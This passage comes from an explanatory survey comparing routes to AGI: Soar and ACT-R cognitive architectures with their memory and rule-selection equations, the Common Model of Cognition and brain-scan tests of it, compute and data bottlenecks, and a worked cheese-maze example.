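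Episodic memory grows even if the agent learns nothing useful. An agent that makes a decision every 50 milliseconds produces 20 snapshots a second. Some Soar agents have run for 30 days without stopping, and at that rate they would accumulate

20 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 52 million snapshots

Soar saves space by storing only what changed from one snapshot to the next. Retrieving a recent experience takes the same time however many are stored, but retrieving an old one gradually becomes slower. The agent can also leave out constantly changing details, such as raw sensor readings, though it may need them later. Forgetting is another option, and Soar's bibliography, *Publications*, lists two 2012 papers on it, including one about keeping an agent competent while it discards what it has learned.

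According to Laird, each of Soar's main long-term memories has held millions of items, and some have held tens of millions, without making the agent too slow to react. People did not have to write all those items by hand, since an agent can import a database or record its own experiences. But it is much easier to give an agent a large store of facts and snapshots than the knowledge of how to use them.

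### What is still missing

Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities that he considers important for a human-like agent, drawing partly on a list Newell published in 1990. A rating of "yes" means that Soar agents have the capability to a significant extent, and "partial" means that some agents have shown aspects of it.

| Rating | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Yes | Flexible behaviour; pursuit of goals; real-time operation; operation in complex environments; symbolic reasoning; visual and spatial reasoning; use of many kinds of knowledge; reasoning about the past and future |
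| Partial | Language; learning from experience; autonomy within a social community; reasoning about its own thinking; emotion |
| No | A sense of self; core and commonsense knowledge |

Laird warns against reading eight out of 15 as good progress. A "yes" means that researchers have demonstrated a capability on some tasks, not that it is broad enough for every task a general agent might face. By a harsher standard, he says, many of the eight would be only partial. He is also stricter about learning than Newell, who had rated it "yes". Soar agents cannot learn new perceptual categories by themselves, and their designers have to plan for learning when they build the agents.

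Soar's lack of common sense matters to the original argument. If Soar merely lacks the right facts and rules, people can supply them, or a language model might. But Laird considers it an open question whether Soar's memories can represent commonsense knowledge well enough, and whether its learning mechanisms could acquire it. If they cannot, the fixed part of the design is wrong or incomplete, and adding knowledge will not make the system general.

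After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird thinks it most lacks the ability to bootstrap itself, meaning to start with the architecture and some innate knowledge and become capable across a wide range of tasks. Soar's developers have shown that one unchanged architecture can support simulated pilots, robots, word puzzles and dozens of games, but in each case people either wrote the essential knowledge in advance or taught it to the agent step by step. No Soar agent has yet shown that it can master such a range of tasks largely on its own.

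## ACT-R and the Common Model of Cognition

While Soar's developers mostly want capable agents, ACT-R's mostly want a correct theory of human thought. They write the theory as a program so that it makes exact predictions, which they compare with people's reaction times, errors and brain activity. But people have also built real-world agents in ACT-R and models of human behaviour in Soar, as Laird (2022) notes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*.

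ACT-R's route to AGI is indirect. People have general intelligence, so if ACT-R captures the fixed mechanisms behind it, a machine with those mechanisms and enough knowledge should be generally intelligent. The argument resembles the one for brain emulation, except that ACT-R's developers copy the mind's functions but not the brain's neurons. When two designs would both work in a machine, they can also use data on people to choose between them.

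ACT-R stands for "adaptive control of thought–rational". According to *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, it is called "rational" because its developers assume that human memory and decision-making have adapted to the statistics of the world people live in. They can therefore work out how a well-adapted memory would behave and test whether human memory behaves that way.

### Modules, buffers and one rule at a time

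Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, describe ACT-R as a set of modules that work in parallel, each on its own kind of information. A module may do a great deal of work internally, but the rest of the system can use only what it puts in its buffer. A buffer holds a single chunk, which in ACT-R means one unit of knowledge, such as "8 + 4 = 12". (In Soar, a chunk is a learned rule.)

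| Module | What its buffer holds | Proposed brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Visual, "where" | The location of an object | Upper visual pathway |
| Visual, "what" | The identity of the object the agent is attending to | Lower visual pathway |
| Manual | Commands to the hands | Motor cortex |
| Declarative | The fact the agent has just retrieved | Lower side of the prefrontal cortex |
| Goal | What the agent is trying to do | Upper side of the prefrontal cortex, among others |
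| Imaginal | A mental picture of the problem | Parietal cortex |

The production rules can read only the buffers. In each cycle, one matching rule fires. It can change a buffer, request a fact or a closer look at something, or start a movement. The modules then update their buffers and the next cycle begins. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, so ACT-R fires at most about 20 rules a second. Anderson and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select the rule.

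If people can fire only one rule at a time, doing two things at once should sometimes slow them down. In a 1997 experiment, volunteers practised naming the pitch of a tone aloud, which took them 445 milliseconds, and pressing a key to show where a symbol had appeared, which took 279. When they did both at once, the times were 456 and 283 milliseconds. ACT-R can explain why the delay was so small. People take longer to identify a tone than a position, so the two tasks usually need the central rule system at different moments. At worst, one task would have to wait 50 milliseconds for the other. Other researchers later estimated the longest delay at 20 to 40 milliseconds and argued against a central bottleneck, though they could not rule out a delay of 50 milliseconds.

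An ACT-R agent has very little working memory, so it must store many intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them later. Laird says developers of real-world agents often add extra buffers to avoid this. Soar's working memory has no size limit, which makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to reproduce the way people manage short-term memory.

### Which facts come to mind

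People sometimes fail to recall a fact they know, or take a while to do so. In ACT-R, both depend on the activation of the fact's chunk. Its base level, B, reflects how often and how recently the agent has used it:

B = ln(t<sub>1</sub><sup>−d</sup> + t<sub>2</sub><sup>−d</sup> + … + t<sub>n</sub><sup>−d</sup>)

Each t is the number of seconds since one of the n earlier uses, and d is the rate of decay, which researchers nearly always set to 0.5. Anderson and Schooler arrived at this formula in 1991 by studying how well an item's past occurrences predict when someone will need it again. B tracks the logarithm of the odds that someone will need the item.

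The current situation can add to the base level. The total activation, A, is

A = B + W<sub>1</sub>S<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>S<sub>2</sub> + …

with one term for each element of the current goal. W is the attention that the element receives, and S is the strength of its association with the fact. An element linked to many facts has a weaker association with each of them.

The agent can retrieve a chunk only if its activation exceeds a threshold, τ. Activation also varies randomly from moment to moment, by an amount that depends on the noise setting s. The probability of recall is

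P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(A − τ)/s</sup>)

and the time a successful retrieval takes is

T = F e<sup>−A</sup>

where F converts activation into seconds.

Suppose a person used a fact 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago, and nothing in the current situation is associated with it. With d at 0.5, its activation is

ln(0.316 + 0.1 + 0.032) ≈ −0.80

If the threshold is −1 and the noise is 0.25, the probability of recall is

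1 / (1 + e<sup>−(−0.80 + 1)/0.25</sup>) ≈ 0.69

Anderson and colleagues found that in many models F is close to 0.35e<sup>τ</sup>, which would make the retrieval take about 0.29 seconds. If the person doesn't use the fact for another 1,000 seconds, its activation drops to −2.48 and the probability of recall to about 0.3 per cent.

Ranking facts by how likely an agent is to need them can lead to forgetting, but it also helps the agent find the right fact among millions. Soar's developers adopted base-level activation for this purpose, and Laird traces it to ACT, the theory of human memory that preceded ACT-R.

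### Choosing rules and learning new ones

When several rules match, ACT-R compares their utilities. In the 2004 version, the utility of a rule is

U = PG − C

Here P is the estimated probability that the agent will reach its goal if it uses the rule, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, usually in time. The agent learns P and C from experience. Utilities are noisy too, so the best rule does not always win. The probability of choosing rule i is

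e<sup>U<sub>i</sub>/k</sup> / (e<sup>U<sub>1</sub>/k</sup> + e<sup>U<sub>2</sub>/k</sup> + …)

where k sets the amount of noise.

In one experiment from the 1960s, people repeatedly guessed which of two buttons would light up. One did so 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Anderson and colleagues modelled this with one rule for each button, equal costs, and a value of 2.25 for G/k that they chose to fit the data. In the long run, the model would choose the likelier button with probability

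1 / (1 + e<sup>−(0.9 − 0.1) × 2.25</sup>) ≈ 0.86

People often behave like this, choosing each option about as often as it succeeds. This is a poor strategy, because the model would be right about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if it always chose the likelier button. A more accurate model of people can therefore be a less capable agent. An engineer would want to reduce the noise once the agent had learned the odds, but a psychologist has to keep it to match human behaviour.

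ACT-R learns new rules by combining two that fire in succession. Suppose a volunteer has memorised that the word "vanilla" goes with the number 7. At first, one rule starts a memory search for the number that goes with the word, and another types the result. ACT-R merges them into a rule that types 7 on seeing "vanilla", without searching memory. It cannot merge two rules if the second has to wait for visual input, because the agent would then act on a word it had not yet read.

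The result resembles Soar's chunking, but the new rule takes over gradually. Its estimated chance of success starts at zero. Each time the agent creates the rule again, the estimate rises by 5 per cent of the remaining gap between it and the original rule's estimate, so it gets halfway after about 14 repetitions.

### Comparing the predictions with people

In a 1985 experiment, Peter Pirolli and Anderson had people practise recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. According to ACT-R, appearing in three weakens the association with each sentence. With the values that researchers had used for similar experiments, the sentence loses

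ln 3 / 3 ≈ 0.37

units of activation if either the person or the place appears three times, and 0.73 if both do. Retrieval should then take about 2.1 times as long. Practice raises activation by roughly half the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so a person would need just over four times as much practice to make up the difference.

The predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986. This is more impressive because the correlation doesn't depend on the two numbers the modellers fitted, F and the time needed to read the sentence and press a key. However, it shows only that the times rose and fell together, and another theory in which practice helps and extra associations hurt might do nearly as well.

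A simulated radar task was a harder test because it combined vision, memory, decisions and hand movements. Sixteen people learned to identify aircraft on a screen, as an officer on a US Navy ship would. Over two days, they improved from 12.1 correct identifications per six-minute session to 30.4, out of a possible 32. The ACT-R model received the same 13 instructions as the participants, in simplified English, stored them as facts, and gradually turned them into rules.

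The model's times for each stage of the task were close to people's and improved at a similar rate. In one case, the gap between two keystrokes shrank from 1.74 seconds to 0.30, because the model at first had to recall the instructions and search the menu for the right key, but by the end was limited only by how fast a finger can move. The model's gaze also moved between the useful parts of the screen in about the same proportions as people's, once the researchers excluded the 51 per cent of human eye movements that went to places with no information.

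The system can configure itself in this way only for tasks that someone can describe in its restricted language, using actions it can already perform, though Anderson and colleagues say it can do so for any task. They also assumed that the model never forgot an instruction.

In a third study, people solved made-up algebra problems for five days, and researchers scanned their brains on the first and last days. ACT-R correctly predicted that the motor region's response would change in timing but not in strength, that the parietal region would be more active on longer problems however much people had practised, and that the prefrontal region would need less time for retrieval with practice.

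Activity in the basal ganglia rose on the first day but not on the fifth. Under ACT-R, it should not have risen at all, because rules fire at about the same rate whether or not a person is working on a problem. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the extra activity came from learning new rules, but they had no theory to predict it. They also acknowledged that some brain areas communicate directly, so not all thinking can pass through the basal ganglia.

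### Are good fits too easy?

In 2000, Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler criticised psychologists for treating a model's good fit to data as strong evidence for the model, since a model with enough adjustable parameters may be able to match almost any result. Anderson and colleagues deny that ACT-R could fit any pattern of data, but they agree that the best answer is to stop adjusting parameters for each experiment. For the radar model, they listed 11 parameters and estimated only two from the data: the threshold for recalling a fact and the time needed to understand a word on the screen. They took the others from earlier models or used standard values.

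Modellers have even more freedom in choosing rules and facts than in setting the numbers. If a model fails, the modeller can rewrite it without changing the architecture. Newell made much the same complaint about psychology in 1973. In the radar study, the model built its own rules from instructions, which removed much of this freedom and makes the study better evidence for ACT-R than the sentence experiment. The model still depended on the researchers' translation of the instructions.

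### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published "A Standard Model of the Mind", which summarized what they thought researchers on cognitive architectures now agreed on. The model later became known as the Common Model of Cognition. Laird works on Soar, Lebiere on ACT-R, and Rosenbloom, who had helped develop Soar, on a newer architecture called Sigma.

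Sigma combines rules with probabilities. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) identifies its main mechanism as a factor graph, a network that breaks a large problem into small constraints on a few variables each. The constraints exchange messages until the system has a belief about every variable, and Sigma uses those beliefs to decide what to do. Suppose a robot's camera gives a 60 per cent chance that an object is a cup and 40 per cent that it is a bowl, but three quarters of the objects on that shelf are bowls. Multiplying the numbers for each possibility gives

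cup: 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

bowl: 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30

so the object is a bowl with probability 2/3. A strict rule fits into the same network as a constraint that gives forbidden combinations a weight of zero. *Toward an idiomatic framework for cognitive robotics* describes a layered design in which everything from reasoning to a robot's maps runs on top of one small architecture.

The Common Model has five components: perception, working memory, procedural memory for skills, declarative memory for facts and experiences, and motor control. They run in parallel and communicate through working memory, apart from a direct link between perception and motor control. About every 50 milliseconds, procedural memory selects one action, which may be purely mental. Planning and language have no components of their own and must arise from long sequences of these actions. Learning changes the contents of the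 memories but not how the components are connected.

Laird's comparison shows how much room this leaves for different designs.

| Feature | ACT-R | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | One chunk in each of a fixed set of buffers | A network of any size |
| Unit of skill | A single rule | An operator with several rules |
| If no action is possible | No report in any buffer | A substate that describes the impasse |
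| Forgetting in working memory | New contents overwrite old ones | Possible, but developers rarely use it |

The model is also deliberately incomplete. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *2017 Symposium* page, features are usually missing because researchers have not agreed about them, and they may still be important. Emotion was one such gap. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) suggests adding one module for emotion and another for assessing the agent's own thinking, both with links throughout the system.

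*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) treats metacognition as part of ordinary cognition. Metacognition is reasoning about one's own thinking, such as noticing that a plan depends on a doubtful memory. Under the proposal, an agent would reason about its own thinking much as it reasons about anything else. Some other architectures, including MIDCA and Clarion, instead have special metacognitive modules that supervise the rest.

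For this to work, the agent needs information about what its mind is doing. In Soar and ACT-R, a module can report that it is busy or has failed, and a Soar agent can examine the reason for an impasse. But agents in either architecture cannot read the activation of their own memories. Laird describes this as a "wall" between an agent's knowledge and the numbers the architecture keeps about that knowledge. An agent can only infer how secure a memory is, for example from how long it took to retrieve. Neither extension yet has a test comparable to ACT-R's radar study.

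Some researchers doubt that the field has converged as much as the Common Model suggests. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, object to a "glaring omission" and question the standard of evidence for convergence. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) argues that the comparison with the Standard Model of physics fails, partly because psychology has no symmetry laws that would make such a model predictive. It also warns that a premature consensus could sideline promising alternatives. *The emergence of enhanced intelligence in a brain-inspired cognitive architecture* reports that the Causal Cognitive Architecture does not fit the Common Model, citing the model's separate stores for facts and skills.

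The agreement is also weaker evidence because the three architectures do not have independent origins. ACT-R and Soar both use the production rules that Newell recommended, and Rosenbloom worked on Soar before working on Sigma.

### Testing the Common Model on brain scans

Brain scans provide evidence from outside this small community. In 2021, Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model on scans of 200 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. Hake, Sibert and Stocco describe the test in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*. The volunteers had done six tasks involving language, mathematics, decisions and judging other people, among other things. The researchers matched each of the model's five components to a brain region, such as the prefrontal cortex for working memory and the basal ganglia for procedural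 memory.

They then used dynamic causal modelling, which treats the activity of the regions as

dy/dt = Ay + Cx

In *The Structured Mind at Rest*, Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022) define y as the list of each region's activity, A as the strength of each region's influence on the others, and Cx as the effect of outside events, such as a picture appearing on a screen. A theory of the brain's architecture specifies which influences in A can exist. The researchers estimated the strengths of those influences from the scans and compared how well each theory explained the data.

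Six alternative models had the same five regions as the Common Model but linked them differently. In three, all signals passed through a central hub, which was the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe. In the other three, signals moved forward from perception to action, passing through the memory regions in different orders. The Common Model explained the data better than any of the six. It also performed best in Sibert and colleagues' later study of 168 people resting in the scanner.

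This method can only rank the theories researchers put into it, so Hake and colleagues reanalysed the task data without assuming an architecture. They used Granger causality, which counts one brain region as influencing another if the first region's past activity improves predictions of the second's future activity. The resulting network agreed with the Common Model on 22 of 25 possible links. It also had links from perception and action to long-term memory, which the Common Model lacks. These links might help the brain store what it saw and did.

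Five regions can have only 20 one-way links between them, so the total of 25 must include each region's influence on itself. Those five self-links probably do little to distinguish the theories. The networks for individual tasks also differed considerably before the researchers combined them. Sibert and colleagues note that the Common Model is broadly a hub model centred on the prefrontal cortex, with an extra link between perception and action, so the competition was narrower than it sounds.

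The scans support the model as a rough map of how large brain regions influence one another. They cannot show whether the brain uses rules, because the scanner took an image only every 0.72 seconds, enough time for 14 of the model's cycles, and each region contained a huge number of neurons. The test is even less informative about how to build an AGI. Soar has all five components and still lacks common sense, so the layout is not sufficient for general intelligence. No scan of a human brain could show that the layout is necessary either, because a machine with a different one might be just as intelligent.

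### Hundreds of architectures, few shared tests

ACT-R, Soar and Sigma are three of the several hundred cognitive architectures that researchers had proposed by the mid-2010s. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) covers more than 900 practical projects that used the architectures it surveys. The number of projects shows that the architectures were useful, but it doesn't show which design was best, because developers usually chose their own tasks. Anderson and colleagues could cite only one report, from 2001, that compared several architectures on the same task.

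Without shared tests, researchers can't easily separate the contribution of an architecture from that of the knowledge people put into it. TacAir-Soar and ACT-R's radar operator both did military aviation work, but TacAir-Soar had to complete missions, while the radar operator had to take as long over each keystroke as a person would. To compare the architectures, researchers would have to give both the same job and the same starting knowledge, then measure how much each could learn without further help.

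## Which shortage stops each route: computation, data or understanding

A route to AGI can stall because computers are too slow, developers lack data, or nobody understands what to build. Imagining unlimited computation, then unlimited data, then unlimited understanding shows which of the three each route needs most.

### Hardware or software

In 2010 people usually asked only whether hardware or software was the limit. Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge had argued that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060, because cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within several decades and researchers would probably write the software within two decades after that. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined this argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*.

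Critics mostly disputed the step from better hardware to better software. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the work, reported that better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often helped more. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Sandberg suggested that progress in AI depended on rare insights, which 10,000 people working for a year would be no more likely to find than 1,000 people working for ten. According to Salamon (2011), most AI researchers of the time also suspected that software was the bottleneck.

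Sandberg thought brain emulation was different because people could speed it up by working harder on scanning and the related neuroscience. But he warned that it might get stuck on the neuroscience and face the same software problem as the rest of AI. The attempts to model the worm support his warning.

His explanation of slow progress in AI has aged more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these multiply the effective supply of computation by

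1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 a year

Most of the algorithmic gains came from many small changes, not a few breakthroughs. This makes it hard to argue that software advances only through rare insights, although making a known method more efficient is easier than inventing a new one.

Asking whether hardware or software is the limit also largely overlooks data. Sandberg mentioned larger datasets only as something that better hardware lets people use. But language models required a great deal of human writing as well as chips, and the older routes have their own data shortages that better chips won't fix.

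### Unlimited computation

Of the three routes, AIXI would gain the most from unlimited computation, because AIXItl could approximate it more and more closely by running longer programs for more steps. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap, gives AIXI as an example of code that would be superintelligent on a powerful enough computer. He adds that such a computer is physically impossible, and that the agent would probably destroy the world. AIXI's designers would still have to choose a reward and a universal computer, and a bad choice of either could ruin the agent. The agent would also still need experience, because calculation can't replace observation.

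With unlimited computation, Soar could look ahead through every possible game of chess, because its rules can state exactly what each move does. It could not plan a meal in the same way unless someone gave it rules for what happens to an egg in a hot pan. Brain modellers with unlimited computation could simulate neurons in as much detail as they liked, but they would not know which values to put into the equations.

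Search is a poor substitute for measuring a brain or designing an architecture. Testing every possible set of Soar production rules and keeping the best would amount to running AIXItl with Soar's rules as the programming language, and Soar's design would contribute very little. Testing every set of parameter values for a brain model would not work well either, because many different sets could reproduce the same recordings.

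Simulating evolution is a more promising way to replace brain data with computation. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate what it would take to simulate all the nervous systems that have ever lived. Most neurons belong to small animals. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, and giving each as many neurons as a fruit fly makes 10<sup>24</sup>. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover other animals. Simulating a very simple neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second of its life, so running a billion years of evolution in one year would require

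10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> operations a second

Their full range is 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, depending on the neuron model, although the least demanding model they mention implies a minimum of 10<sup>34</sup>. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 reached 10<sup>16</sup>. The first version of Colossus, with a theoretical peak of about 10<sup>20</sup>, would still be too slow by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>. Closing that gap through hardware alone would take almost a century if speed grew 1.5-fold a year.

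Engineers could be much more efficient than evolution at producing intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Engineers could select directly for intelligence with gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say the gain in efficiency might be five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures.

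A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, suggested that training methods that adjust all of a network's parameters at once might save up to ten orders of magnitude of computation compared with random mutation. Judging a creature in an hour instead of over a lifetime might save another five. If both estimates were right and the savings multiplied, the gap for simple neurons would shrink from a factor of 10<sup>17</sup> to 100. Another participant objected that computation is the easy part, because nobody knows which series of tests would favour general intelligence over a collection of special tricks. Computation can therefore replace some understanding, but researchers would still need to know what to select for.

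The fact that evolution produced people does not show that a rerun would succeed. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, anyone who asked how likely it was to arise would live on one of those planets. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It would not matter with unlimited computation, because the simulation could include as many planets as necessary, but a real computer might have the capacity for only one attempt. Shulman and Bostrom think the evolutionary record rules out many ways intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve, but not all.

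If the simulation succeeded, it would produce an AGI but not an emulation, because the evolved brain would not have any existing person's memories. Unlimited computation might therefore make brain scans unnecessary for building an AGI, but not for copying a particular person.

### A perfect brain scan

Suppose instead that someone had a free and complete record of a human brain at one instant, including every synapse and molecule. Only emulation would advance greatly. Its supporters would no longer need thousands of microscopes or millions of years of proofreading.

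Bostrom's book compared emulation with artificial intelligence, biological improvements to human thinking, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. According to the reading group's summary, emulation needs scanning, software that turns scans into models, and hardware to run them. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that emulation would take very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

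A perfect scan would provide only one of the three technologies, and modellers would still lack the rule by which synapses change. A defender of Bostrom could reply that finding this rule is laborious but doesn't require deep theory. With both a perfect scan and unlimited computation, modellers could simulate the molecules themselves, and the changes in the synapses would follow from the physics. With ordinary computers, they would need a simpler rule, and they would have to understand the brain well enough to know which details the rule could leave out.

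Researchers disagreed about emulation's prospects when Bostrom wrote. He and Vincent Müller had asked experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing them to choose several. Among respondents from AGI conferences, 46 per cent chose emulation, compared with none of those from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

A scan of a brain's wiring would help the other two routes less. ACT-R's developers could use it to check, much more precisely than they can with MRI, whether the wiring fits their modules, but it would not give them the person's knowledge of kitchens in a usable form. AIXI's formula has no special term for brain data, so an approximation of it would process the scan like any other file.

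Bostrom expected that work on emulation would probably lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying it accurately, before anyone had even a crude emulation. If so, a perfect brain scan might mostly help engineers design better artificial networks. His article also discussed mathematical approaches and brute-force methods such as simulated evolution. Its most dated feature is the lack of a separate category for training large networks on human writing, which turned out to be the most productive method of the following decade.

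### A complete theory of human thought

Cognitive architectures would gain the most from a complete theory of human cognition, because their developers are trying to write one. Such a theory would settle whether emotion or metacognition needs its own module and explain how children acquire common sense, which Soar lacks.

Even with a theory of how the mind works, engineers might still have a lot left to do. The theory would explain how people learn that a glass breaks when it falls, but the machine would need either the experience itself or a store of knowledge in a form it could use. The theory might also not involve rules and symbols at all. If the best account of the mind were a large network with a few learning rules, engineers could build that network. The cognitive architecture programme would then have achieved its aim, but its main hypothesis, that the mind works by rules and symbols,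 would be wrong.

A theory of human cognition would also help brain emulators decide which molecules to label. They could train a model of a piece of cortex on the task that the real piece performs, as the fly modellers did with motion detection. But anyone who understood human thought that well could probably build an AGI without copying a brain. The theory could also help people approximate AIXI by suggesting which concepts a learner should use in place of raw bits, though it would not speed up a search through all programs.

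### One maze, three routes

The cheese maze, one of the problems that Veness and colleagues used to test MC-AIXI-CTW, makes these needs more concrete and is small enough to work through by hand. A simulated mouse can move up, down, left or right, and at each step it perceives only which of the four neighbouring cells are walls. It gains 10 points for finding the cheese, loses 1 for moving into a free cell and loses 10 for bumping into a wall.

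Suppose the maze is a passage five cells long, with a corridor two cells deep leading down from each end and from the middle. The cheese is at the bottom of the middle corridor. In the upper cell of every corridor, the mouse perceives the same thing, a wall on each side. A mouse without memory would have to make the same move in all three. If it always went up, it would never reach the cheese, and if it always went down, it could get stuck in a side corridor, moving back and forth between the two cells.

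Now suppose the mouse knows the maze but wakes in the upper cell of a corridor without knowing which one. If it goes down, it finds the cheese at once in the middle corridor and scores 10. In either side corridor it has to come back and go round, and scores 4. If it goes up first, it can tell from the walls where it is, and it scores 8 from the middle corridor or 6 from a side one. The averages are

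down first: (10 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 6

up first: (8 + 6 + 6) / 3 ≈ 6.7

The mouse should therefore use its first move to find out where it is.

Veness and colleagues ran their agent in the cheese maze. Before it started, they chose how to encode the actions and percepts, how far ahead it would plan (eight steps) and how much it would remember (96 bits, which covers between eight and nine steps at 11 bits each). They did not give it a map, or even tell it that going up and then down leads back to the same place.

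The agent learned by exploring, and according to its settings, it still moved at random 78 per cent of the time after 2,500 steps. By then, its model was good enough for it to play nearly optimally when the researchers switched off the random moves. In a further experiment, they had the agent predict its own choices and use these predictions, instead of random moves, to simulate the future. This significantly improved its performance, 12 years before Catt and colleagues developed self-prediction into a theory.

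If the agent could remember only its latest percept, it would confuse the three corridors however long it trained. It would score low and keep making wrong predictions about the cheese. Its developers could test whether the memory limit was the cause by giving it a longer memory. AIXItl would not have this limit, but it would be far too slow to use.

This account of the Soar version is inferred only from how Soar works. A programmer would write rules that propose the four moves, reject moves into walls, and add each new cell to a map in working memory. The map would depend on the programmer's knowledge that places stay where they are and that opposite moves cancel out. The agent would learn the layout as it walked. The maze has 11 cells and ten links between them, and an explorer that backtracks from dead ends crosses each link at most twice, so the agent would find the cheese within 20 moves.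 It could plan later trips on its map, and chunking would turn the plans into rules.

The difference between 20 moves and 2,500 mostly reflects how much the programmer already understood. The Soar agent would also fail differently. If it lacked a rule, it would reach an impasse, and the programmer could inspect the substate to find out why. A false assumption, such as that every move carries the mouse one cell, would be harder to notice. If the floor were slippery and some moves carried the mouse two cells, the agent would draw a wrong map and might follow it into a wall.

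Running an emulated mouse in the maze is even more hypothetical, because nobody has a mouse connectome. Before the first trial, researchers would need to scan a mouse's brain, fill in the values the scan missed, and connect the model to a virtual body that provided signals for touch and hunger. The copy would start with everything the mouse had inherited or learned, including how to explore. To remember the next day where the cheese was, it would also need working rules for plasticity.

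An emulated mouse might fail a maze test by lying still, by having the equivalent of a seizure, or by exploring normally every day without improving. Its behaviour alone would not reveal which of the emulation's millions of values was wrong. A high score would not prove success either, because a copy that learned the maze in five trials would be a bad emulation if the original mouse had needed 100. The researchers would therefore have to test the living mouse in the same maze before they scanned its brain.

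### What each route needs, and how to tell if it worked

| | Whole-brain emulation | AIXI approximation | Cognitive architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must understand | How neurons and synapses respond and change, and which details a model can omit | Which shortcuts preserve good performance, and what to reward | The mind's fixed mechanisms, and how to represent and acquire common sense |
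| What they must measure | One brain's wiring and molecules, plus recordings from living brains | Nothing beforehand, but the agent needs a lot of experience | Human behaviour, and the knowledge that each task requires |
| Computation | About 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second for a fairly detailed human brain | A workstation for small problems, but doubling with every extra bit of program length for AIXItl | Usually an ordinary computer |
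| Is partial success useful? | For neuroscience, yes; as a working mind, perhaps not until late | Yes, as a better predictor or planner | Yes, as an agent for particular jobs |
| Evidence that it worked | It behaves and learns like the original | It earns high rewards in many unfamiliar environments | It masters unfamiliar tasks without new hand-written rules |

The entry on partial emulation is the most debatable. Another participant in the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* discussion compared emulation to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, where better lockpicks give the thief nothing until the door opens. This comparison works best if a brain needs nearly all its parts to be right before it can think at all, and nobody knows whether it does. But a brain model can be useful without being complete or accurate. Bostrom expected early emulations to be distorted and only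 roughly human, and a distorted mind that could do some human jobs would still be valuable.

Partial progress is also hard to measure. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, surveyed four types of AGI design: symbolic designs, which use explicit rules and facts; emergentist designs, which rely on intelligence arising from many simple units; hybrids of the two; and universalist designs, which descend from theories such as AIXI. He concluded that a finished human-level AGI might be fairly simple to recognise, for instance by having a robot graduate from school or university, but that measures of partial progress were controversial.

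His categories describe how a system works rather than what its builders lack. Soar and AIXI fit them easily. A brain emulation is harder to place because its builders would copy a design without having to decide whether it was symbolic or emergentist. A large language model is a network of simple units, but developers now connect it to search engines and conventional programs, so it could count as emergentist or hybrid.

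Goertzel's confidence about recognizing when AGI has been achieved has held up less well than his doubts about partial progress. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Few university graduates could do either, yet Genewein and colleagues still describe AGI as a goal that may be within reach, not one already achieved.

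## Designed structure or learning at scale

People designed Soar's memories and decision cycle, and wrote or taught most of the knowledge its agents use. Large language models get most of their knowledge from training on text. Both approaches mix design with learning, so the disagreement is about which parts of a general intelligence people have to design and which they can leave to training.

### The bitter lesson

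In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Most researchers, he argues, work as if their computers will never improve, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to make a program better. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

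Suppose hand-written knowledge makes one program as good as a plain learning program with 100 times its computing power. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the learning program can make up the difference in

ln 100 / ln 1.5 ≈ 11 years

If its developers also spend 2.5 times as much each year, they need only about three and a half years. The first program can also run on faster computers, but they don't add any rules to its list.

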